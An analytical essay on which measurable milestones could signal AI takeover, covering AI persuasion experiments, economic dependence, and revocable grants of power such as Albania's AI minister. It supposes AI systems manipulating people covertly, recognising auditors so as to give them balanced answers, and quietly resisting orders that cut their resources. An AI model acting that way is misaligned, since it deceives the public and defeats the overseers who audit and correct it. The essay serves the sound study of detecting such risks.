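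Crash investigators can check which near misses resemble real crashes, but nobody knows which incidents would come before an AI takeover. The 2026 intrusions left transcripts, stolen credentials and a malicious package that a public software site removed within about an hour. An AI adviser that gradually changed a government's mind might leave nothing that anybody would think to report.

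## What could be measured if AI gained power by manipulating people?

Researchers can measure how much AI changes people's minds even if nobody has reported an incident. In large experiments in 2025 and 2026, AI models changed people's political opinions more than advertisements usually do, and more than champion debaters could. Forecasters could base a milestone on these results, but the models were following researchers' instructions, and a takeover milestone has to be specific to AI systems that change people's minds for their own purposes.

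### Persuasion and manipulation

Ordinary influence is any effect on what people believe or do, such as a map app's effect on which road drivers take. Persuasion is influence through reasons that people can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, perhaps by deceiving them, exploiting their fears or hiding who is speaking and why.

It can be hard to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. Suppose an AI model gives a voter twenty facts in favour of a new dam and leaves out the five best arguments against it. Every statement would pass a fact-check, and a survey would record the same change of opinion whether the omission was careless or deliberate. A forecaster who counts only proven lies will miss manipulation of this kind, but one who counts every change of opinion as manipulation will raise a false alarm whenever a chatbot talks somebody out of a conspiracy theory.

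*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens to the user instead of at the AI model's tactics. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view. Neither a change in behaviour nor deference counts as disempowerment by itself, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting on their own values. This definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require working out what the AI model intended. But it also covers honest mistakes, so it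 can't identify a takeover without further evidence.

### How far one conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

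Hause Lin and colleagues published similar experiments on elections in December 2025. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and that about a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among voters who opposed the model's candidate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times as much as advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

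*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and practice against the AI didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

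The AI models seem to have won by providing more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and only 12 when slowed down. But in the 2025 experiments, instructing GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive while reducing its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

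Participants in a 2026 study could not reliably tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Whether they thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. A survey that asked people whether an AI model had misled them would therefore be a poor measure of manipulation.

The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's politics for long, but many people talk to an AI assistant every day. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points, 40% of any effect survives each month, and the effects add up. The person's views would eventually be about 17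 points from where they started after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. Real people might get bored or become harder to persuade.

The experiments also relied on volunteers who completed a long political conversation. Outside a study, people can leave, and they hear opposing views. They may also be harder to persuade if they think a model is politically biased, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests. An AI system seeking influence would then have a reason to appear neutral.

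### An experiment that nobody noticed

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew an AI model would try to persuade them. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

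*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that comments tailored to what another AI model had inferred about the reader earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. These figures need some caution because the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, as those posts were later deleted, and because a delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of changed opinion. The more important result for a milestone is that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

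The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it after they had finished. The forum's moderators then told its members in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand. The university later said the researchers would not publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

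Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, but Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* notes some confusion over the order of events. Reddit's systems caught 62% of the accounts if it removed all 21 before the disclosure, and none if it removed them afterwards. Even the higher figure would show only that Reddit could recognise fake accounts, because it can remove an account without knowing the account's purpose.

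### Tracing a change of opinion to AI

An obvious milestone is a shift in public opinion that researchers can trace to AI. Ordinary polls can't separate AI's influence from that of prices, scandals and wars. A developer could measure its assistant's influence by randomly giving consenting users one of two versions and surveying both groups later. If the versions have the same effect, the expected difference between the groups is zero. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

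Small shifts require enormous samples. The table assumes that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 |

Academics could detect a shift of 1 or 2 points. Only a developer or a very large platform could detect a shift of a tenth of a point, and it might be reluctant to publish the result. Asking the same people before and after would reduce the number of people needed, but a shift that small would still be hard to detect.

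A measured shift in opinion doesn't show whose purpose it served. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. The survey results would be the same whether a company secretly chose those positions or the model chose them on its own.

One clue would be a shift in public opinion that helps AI systems and that no user asked for. Suppose two rival parties use the same model to campaign for opposite policies, and both sets of voters become less willing to let the government switch AI systems off. Neither party's instructions would explain that. It would be a good reason to investigate, but some biases are accidental. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. That result can be explained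 without supposing that the models had a political plan.

### What people read

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument about human influence to culture, which they take to include beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Until now, ideas have spread only when people repeated them. AI systems can also create, select and pass on ideas, so an idea might spread because it suits those systems.

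Their account suggests measuring how much widely read material AI writes, and how much of the rest reaches people through AI summaries and recommendations. In 2020, AI wrote almost none of this material. Platforms are best placed to measure AI's share now because they know how many people read each item, and one AI-written article with ten million readers matters more than a million that nobody opens. Deciding which articles count as AI-written is harder, since a journalist may accept an AI model's outline and half its sentences and then rewrite the ending.

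A high share could just mean that people find AI convenient for writing what they already wanted to say. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where AI makes most cultural works for human audiences as "not obviously bad in and of itself", although people would be less able to steer their culture.

Another, more specific proposal is to track patterns that spread between AI models without anyone choosing to spread them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Nobody had planned this and the harm was small, but researchers could look for other patterns that spread the same way. Tracking them would come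 closer to measuring a loss of human influence than counting AI-written articles would.

### Advice on personal decisions

Some people ask AI what to believe, whom to leave and what to say. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rather than people read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that Claude might distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their values.

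The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, this would be 76,000. Moderate or severe problems were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user's view of reality had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

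These cases usually involved flattery rather than an AI model recruiting people to a cause. Users asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, it agreed, and they built on the answer. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. In a separate sample of rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

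The method has large blind spots. It covers one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it would miss a slight but consistent slant in advice over a year. The researchers usually can't see what users do afterwards. The grading is also approximate. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases. And because a Claude model graded conversations with Claude, the grading might miss a bias they shared.

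Dependence on AI for personal decisions could still be a useful milestone. Sharma and colleagues describe at least 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, or about 1 in 390, which gives a rough baseline for one assistant. Other developers could apply the same published instructions to their own records. For a stricter test, researchers could ask whether people postponed decisions during an outage of their assistant.

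Dependence measures how much power an adviser could have. It doesn't show whether the AI system, its developer or anybody else is using that power. It would rise before a takeover by manipulation, but also if AI gave excellent advice and people sensibly took it.

### Political advertising

Advertising is easier to measure. At each election, researchers could add up what campaigns spend on AI-generated advertisements, count how many of these carry a notice that AI helped make them, and compare both figures with the previous election. Platforms that sell the advertising could help, because they know who paid for each advertisement and how many people saw it.

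The count of undisclosed advertisements would probably be too low, since labeled videos are easier to identify than realistic unlabeled ones. It would also miss private conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

Even a complete count of AI-generated political advertisements would be a bad milestone for a takeover. Candidates and their supporters buy advertisements to win elections, so the total could rise steeply even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. An advertisement that no human had commissioned would be much more informative, but to find one, investigators would have to trace the payment as well as analyse the video.

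### Losses that nobody reports

Damage thresholds are a poor measure of manipulation because people usually report a loss only when they think they have suffered one. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that an AI assistant encouraged, sometimes losing money or relationships, and most of them still held those beliefs. They might blame the bank or a former partner, but they would be unlikely to report that AI had harmed them.

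Even accurate and complete financial records would sometimes show no loss from manipulation. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The charity's accounts would show only gifts, even if an AI system had deceived the donors.

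The same is true of political decisions. Suppose an AI adviser persuades a country's voters to oppose a law requiring an off switch in every large data centre, and companies save $2 billion in building costs. To record a loss, an economist would have to establish what the voters would have wanted without the adviser, but by then the voters would say they never wanted the law.

Most of the measured losses from manipulation would come from scams, because victims eventually notice that their money is gone. Criminals run those scams for their own benefit, so the total could pass a billion dollars without any misaligned AI. It could also stay near zero while an AI system changed the views of half a country.

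### Would a large campaign leave traces?

Sceptics can reply that a campaign large enough to change a country's politics would be too large to hide. It would need many accounts or conversations, and analysts could look for repeated arguments, odd posting times and groups of people whose opinions moved together. The experiments support this reply. They found that effects fade within months, so a manipulator has to keep coming back. They also found that AI loses its advantage over expert humans when it writes like them, so a system that posed as an ordinary person would have to give up much of its speed and volume. For example, the Zurich accounts typically waited about 15 minutes before replying.

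This argument is strong for fake people on social media but weaker for AI assistants, which don't need to pretend to be human. Their users start the conversations and expect long, instant answers full of facts. A slight bias in those answers would create no suspicious accounts, and if it moved opinion by a tenth of a point, outside researchers would struggle to detect it in a survey.

It might be better to examine the assistants' answers directly. Auditors posing as ordinary users could ask each popular assistant the same questions thousands of times and check whether its advice favoured giving AI systems more access or less oversight. They could repeat the test with every new version and compare rival companies' models. They wouldn't need the developers' cooperation, but a model that recognised the auditors could give them balanced answers. The test would also work only for advice that many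 people receive. If an AI system needed to convince just a dozen officials, it could give misleading answers only to them, and that would be too few people for any of these statistics to reveal the manipulation.

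## What could be measured if AI gained power through economic pressure?

Under economic pressure, a company director who distrusts an AI system can still hand it more decisions, because competitors that have done so charge less. Economists already measure a good deal of this, including how many businesses use AI and what they pay for it, but they know much less about whether those businesses could stop using it.

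### How refusing becomes too expensive

Suppose an AI system orders stock for food wholesalers better than human buyers do. Wholesalers that let it order without approval waste less food and cut their prices, and those that check every order lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can copy an AI system cheaply and run it all night, and that employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage laws for people but not for software. They also quote an argument by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that automated companies may prefer to trade with each other because they close deals faster. If so, a wholesaler that checks every order could also lose its suppliers.

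Meanwhile, people lose the skills needed to go back to working without AI. Once they expect AI to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." Switching the system off after one year means rehiring last year's buyers, but after ten years it means empty shelves while new buyers learn the job. If a government would pay up to $10 billion to get rid of a system it distrusted, and the cost rose from $1 billion to $40 billion, it would no longer be willing to switch the system off, even though nobody had taken away its ability to do so.

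Economic pressure to adopt AI depends on it giving companies a real advantage, and by early 2026 few had noticed one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected modest effects over the next three. Rules can also remove the pressure. Airlines must all still put two pilots in the cockpit, so no airline is at a disadvantage for doing so. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, since the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

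### Market pressure and leverage

All of this can happen without anyone threatening the wholesalers. Leverage, by contrast, means using other people's dependence to get something from them. It would be leverage if the ordering system delivered late only to wholesalers that were trying out a rival product, but if its supplier raised prices for everyone because electricity cost more, that would be an ordinary market at work.

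Investigators could check whether an AI system punishes customers for leaving by comparing deliveries to customers who have given notice with deliveries to similar customers who haven't. If 9% of deliveries to the first group are late and 3% to the second, the difference should be explained. People may well be responsible, since companies punished disloyal customers long before AI. The delays would count as misaligned power-seeking only if the system's records showed that it caused them for reasons its designers didn't intend.

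AI models can exploit a strong bargaining position. In a simulated vending-machine business that the company Andon Labs ran in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed prices with rival AI sellers and charged a large markup to one that had run short of stock. But it had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was using its leverage for its owner.

The most effective leverage might leave no trace, because a government that knows how much shutting down the AI would cost may never propose it. The AI would then not need to make threats or delay deliveries.

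### AI's share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several economic measures of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. No official series tracks this share. Highfill and Samuels note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line for AI. In June 2026 Vipin Arora, director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year.

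Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) treats AI as if it were a foreign country that buys electricity and computing equipment from people and sells them answers. They started from the electricity that data centres use, worked out how many hours of computing it would power, and priced those hours at rental rates. On this basis, they estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Their *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) puts AI GDP at about $250 billion for 2025, equivalent to roughly 0.8% of US GDP.

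By one estimate, AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% a year after adjusting for quality. That figure would make a poor milestone because the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94% a year. A customer who spent the same amount each year would therefore appear to buy about sixteen times as much as the year before. AI's share of spending is a better guide to its claim on land, power and labour.

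Even that share doesn't show who is in charge. The income goes to companies and their shareholders, and ordinary accounts record it as profit, wages or payments to suppliers. People could have much more control over spending in an economy where AI produces a third of GDP than in one where it produces 5%.

### Who decides, and who pays

Kulveit and colleagues would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. There seems to be no regular public data series on this, so forecasters have to use AI adoption figures, which measure something else.

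The Census Bureau asks US businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results 25.0% had, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the results separately by company size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the survey with data from Ramp, a payments company, and from the consultancy McKinsey. Gallup asks employees about their own use.

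| Who was measured | What counts as use | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, reported in December 2026 |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees | The same | 40.7%, average of six surveys to early October 2026 |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |
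| US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53%, August 2026 |
| US employees | Daily use at work | 16%, August 2026 |

A forecaster asking when half of all businesses will use AI could therefore get the answer "already" or "not for some time", depending on the source and the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 12% of the largest businesses said yes. By February 2026, when the question covered any business function, about 30% said yes. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% probably reflects the new wording.

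None of these figures measures how many decisions AI makes. A business counts as a user whether AI edits its emails or chooses its suppliers. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which suggests that they were still making most of the big decisions themselves. This is weak evidence, because an executive can ask an AI model which factory to close in two minutes. Researchers could learn more by asking each company who proposed its last ten large investments, who could have rejected them, and how often anyone did.

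Kulveit and colleagues' list also includes the scale of unsupervised AI spending, for which there seem to be no regular figures either. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people had used Muse, Meta's personal agent that can shop, and that he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits to meet demand. It is hard to estimate spending from the number of users alone. If 10 million people each let Muse spend $5 a month, the total would be $600 million a year, and at $500 a month it would be $60 billion.

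Payment companies could probably produce the missing figure for unsupervised purchases by AI agents, since Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that let an agent identify itself when it pays. Somebody would still have to define "unsupervised", because software already bids for online advertising space in a fraction of a second, with a person setting the budget but not approving each purchase. A useful series would count purchases that no human saw before payment, and separately count any that fell outside a budget set by a human. The second number should be close to zero, so a rise in it would be much more worrying than a rise in the first.

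### A month without AI

A more direct measure of dependence is the output that would be lost if AI systems were unavailable for a month. For a single company, a simple version is

output lost = monthly output × share that relies on AI × share of that work staff could not cover

In an invented example, wholesaler A has kept 60 trained buyers who mostly do other work but practise ordering by hand one day a month. Wholesaler B has dismissed its buyers and would have to rely on a few managers who remember the job.

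| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly output | $100 million | $100 million |
| Annual spending on AI | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of output that relies on AI | 80% | 80% |
| Share of that work staff could cover | 75% | 10% |
| **Output lost in a month without AI** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** |

Both firms would give the Census Bureau the same answer and look the same in Ramp's payment data, and their employees might use AI equally often. But Firm B would lose more than three times as much, and would find it much harder to refuse requests from the system's supplier.

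Firm B is acting reasonably. If Firm A's buyers cost $100,000 each for the time they keep available, Firm A pays $6 million a year to avoid an extra loss of $52 million. Even if every dollar of lost output is a dollar of lost profit, that is worthwhile only if a month-long outage happens at least once every eight or nine years. Most directors would expect such outages to be rarer and would lay off the buyers. Competition tends to eliminate this kind of defensive spending.

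Firm B would also look better in the accounts. After ten years it has saved $60 million, so it is still ahead even if one month-long outage has cost it the extra $52 million. National accounts could look just as healthy. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at 2.1%. A damage account could correctly show a net gain throughout this path.

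Layoffs are an incomplete substitute for data on fallback staff. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one job in 800. The count leaves out jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, so a firm could lose its last trained buyer without laying anyone off.

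Adding up every firm's losses would not give the loss to the whole economy. If only Firm B's system fails, shops can buy from Firm A, but if every system fails at once, they have no alternative supplier. Adding up sales would also count the same tin of soup twice, at the wholesaler and at the shop, so economists should use value added instead. The loss also depends on how long the failure lasts. Companies can get through a day on existing stock, and in a year they can train new staff.

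### Bans, outages and attacks

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a real test. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

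Many Italians had probably just gone back to ChatGPT, since Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet restrictions. The ban is therefore better evidence of how quickly people evade a shutdown than of what they would lose in a complete one. It also took place when AI models could do far less than they can now.

Failures of other software show how much fallback arrangements matter. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. American Airlines was running almost normally the next day, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up, and estimated its losses at $500 million. The comparison is rough because the airlines may have had different numbers of affected computers, but knowing that both were CrowdStrike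 customers would not have been enough to predict the difference.

In 2017, malicious software known as NotPetya destroyed much of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, but its chairman said shipping volumes fell by only 20% in that time because staff did the work by hand. The attack still cost the company up to $300 million. Staff could manage because they knew how to book and load a ship without the software. They might no longer know how after ten years of leaving those decisions to AI.

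Rather than wait for accidents, regulators could ask large companies, at short notice, to run for a day without AI and publish what share of normal work got done. Repeating the test each year would show whether companies were becoming less able to work without AI. It would also give them a reason to keep some trained staff, since every competitor would face the same test.

### Telling dependence from lost control

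All these numbers would also rise if AI were simply useful. People have grown dependent on electricity, refrigeration and satellite navigation without losing control of their future. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International used much the same measure for GPS, estimating that a 30-day outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and more during the planting season, when farmers use GPS to steer tractors. A forecaster who treated a switch-off cost of $30 billion as a sign of takeover would have wrongly flagged GPS.

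This is a serious objection, and none of the measures so far answers it. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Dependence shows how much power a system's controller would have, so the next question is whether people still control the system. People plainly still control GPS. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered an end to the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, and it became about ten times more accurate that night.

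Forecasters could look for the same responsiveness in AI systems by checking whether people can redirect the gains:

share redirected = change that happened ÷ change that people ordered

Suppose the boards of several companies tell their AI purchasing systems to spend $200 million less on computing and put the money into wages. If $190 million has moved a year later, the share redirected is 95%. If only $60 million has moved because the systems found reasons to keep the rest where it was, the share is 30%. Under ordinary automation, dependence on AI may rise every year while this share stays high. Rising dependence together with a falling share would be much stronger evidence of lost control than either alone.

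The most informative orders are those that take money or access away from AI systems, because a system seeking power could still obey orders that don't threaten it, such as an order to change office suppliers. Even if few of these orders are carried out, there may be an innocent explanation. Long contracts may prevent a quick change, and human managers sometimes ignore their boards too. Auditors would need to compare the result with how often people carry out similar orders.

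Formal ownership is not enough to establish whether humans still hold economic power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to industrialists. Shareholders could likewise keep receiving dividends from companies whose decisions they no longer understood well enough to change.

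A rise in the share of the economy's output that AI systems use for themselves would also be an ambiguous warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up mostly serving AI operations, but Korinek and McKelvey already assume that about half of AI computing goes into research and training instead of serving customers. At present, companies make this investment because they expect people to pay for better models. It would be more alarming if they tried to cut it and couldn't.

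## When does power handed to AI by lawful means count as a step towards takeover?

A parliament can hand power to an AI system with an ordinary vote. The vote is public, but it is hard to use as a milestone because most such votes may be sensible. Parliaments have long delegated decisions they lack the time or expertise to make, and an AI system that allocates a health budget may be no more sinister than a central bank that sets interest rates.

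### Power that people mean to give

Carlsmith counts only unintended disempowerment as a catastrophe. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. Some systems might have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path. But he wants people to choose it knowing what they are doing and why. Christian Tarsney, one of his reviewers, thought it plausible that in some disempowerment scenarios humans should have given the AI systems power but didn't.

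Another reviewer, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, asked for more attention to the possibility that people voluntarily give AI systems power. This is a good objection because such transfers fit badly into Carlsmith's six premises. Suppose a government puts a well-behaved AI system in charge of its courts and finds ten years later that it can't take the courts back. The damage premise is false in this case because no system has sought power in unintended ways, but people have still lost control of their courts.

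A misaligned system may also work to obtain people's consent. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals would have an incentive to get people to deploy it and to appeal to their moral concern for AI, whether or not that concern was justified. He also considers a case in which people share power with a misaligned system because they can't remove it, for instance if it has made too many copies of itself, or aren't willing to do what removal would take. A treaty signed in those circumstances could be entirely lawful, but Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts that the arrangement would last, since the system would still have reasons to seek more power.

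Even a unanimous, fully informed vote to hand all decisions to AI forever would be a takeover, although Carlsmith would not call it a catastrophe. A milestone for takeover therefore has to track whether people can still reverse the decision, and one for catastrophe also has to track whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

### Consent, authority and a way back

A legitimate grant of power plausibly needs informed consent, authority and a practical way to take the power back. For the health budget, consent is informed if legislators know what the system will do and learned it from someone other than the system or its supplier. A minister has authority to delegate the budget only if the law allows it. Authority is harder to establish for permanent grants, because today's voters would be giving away choices that belong to people not yet born. A clause that lets parliament cancel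 the arrangement is worth little if no official still knows how to draw up a health budget.

The way back matters most for tracking a takeover, because people can correct an ignorant or unauthorised grant as long as they can still revoke it. It is also the easiest of the three to observe:

| Question | What an observer could record | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone ever taken the power back? | Attempts to withdraw it, and the share that succeeded | An absence of attempts could mean that everyone is satisfied or that nobody dares. |
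| How long would it take? | Days needed in a drill | Officials may prepare for a drill they know about. |
| Who could replace the system? | Trained staff and rival suppliers | Switching to a rival AI system doesn't return the work to people. |
| How often do human reviewers overrule it? | Share of recommendations they reject | A low share could mean an excellent system or careless reviewers. |

Whether a grant of power can be revoked in time depends on how fast the system can act. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, worry that AI agents working for a government could act before a court had time to stop them, leaving injured citizens to seek compensation afterwards. An annual renewal vote is similarly weak protection against a system that can commit the whole health budget in a week.

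Auditors could make the overruling rate more informative by planting errors. Suppose reviewers in two offices each see 10,000 recommendations and correctly reject 100, so both offices publish an overruling rate of 1%. Auditors then add 200 recommendations they know to be wrong. Reviewers in the first office catch 180 of these, or 90%, so the system there probably made about 111 real mistakes, of which 11 got through. Reviewers in the second office catch only 20, or 10%, which suggests the system there made about 1,000 real mistakes, of which 900 got through.

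### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes him promising that decisions on tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella". A forecaster whose milestone was "a government gives an AI system authority over all its public contracts" might have declared it reached that week.

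It had not been reached by late 2026. On 17 November the public broadcaster still referred to "Minister Diella" in a headline about a new procurement model (Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). But according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the same model, Rama said work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to start, Diella was "preparing" to offer solutions, and humans would still make the decisions. The timetable is also unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn of next year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* has her saying it will start within the autumn.

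Diella's power seems easy to revoke for now. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for it, as Tirana Times (2025) reported, and human officials still run the tenders. If Diella makes no decisions, its overruling rate can't be measured. Its authority is the weakest point, because an opposition leader, Gazmend Bardhi, called the appointment unconstitutional and it was unclear at the time whether parliament would vote on it, according to ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI "Minister" to Fight Corruption* (2025).

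The answers could change without another announcement. Under Rama's plan, Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, and would have access to more than 40 public registers. If Diella writes the specifications and ranks the bids, the official who signs the contract makes the decision only formally. A milestone based on Diella's title was therefore reached too early, in 2025, and would not register the change if real power followed in 2027.

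People could also use Diella to gain power. According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by Diella's first anniversary, investigators were looking into that agency over alleged bid-rigging. Anyone able to adjust how Diella ranked bids could favour a friend's company and tell the losing bidders that a machine had decided.

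### Two military cases

The US military is a rare case where officials have tried to withdraw an AI system. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in March. Because the order was interrupted, the six months only roughly indicate how long officials thought they would need.

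The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could expect to replace one company's models with another's. That protects it well against dependence on a single supplier or a fault in only one model, but would help little if all the available models had similar faults. Being able to switch models also doesn't show whether officers could do the work themselves.

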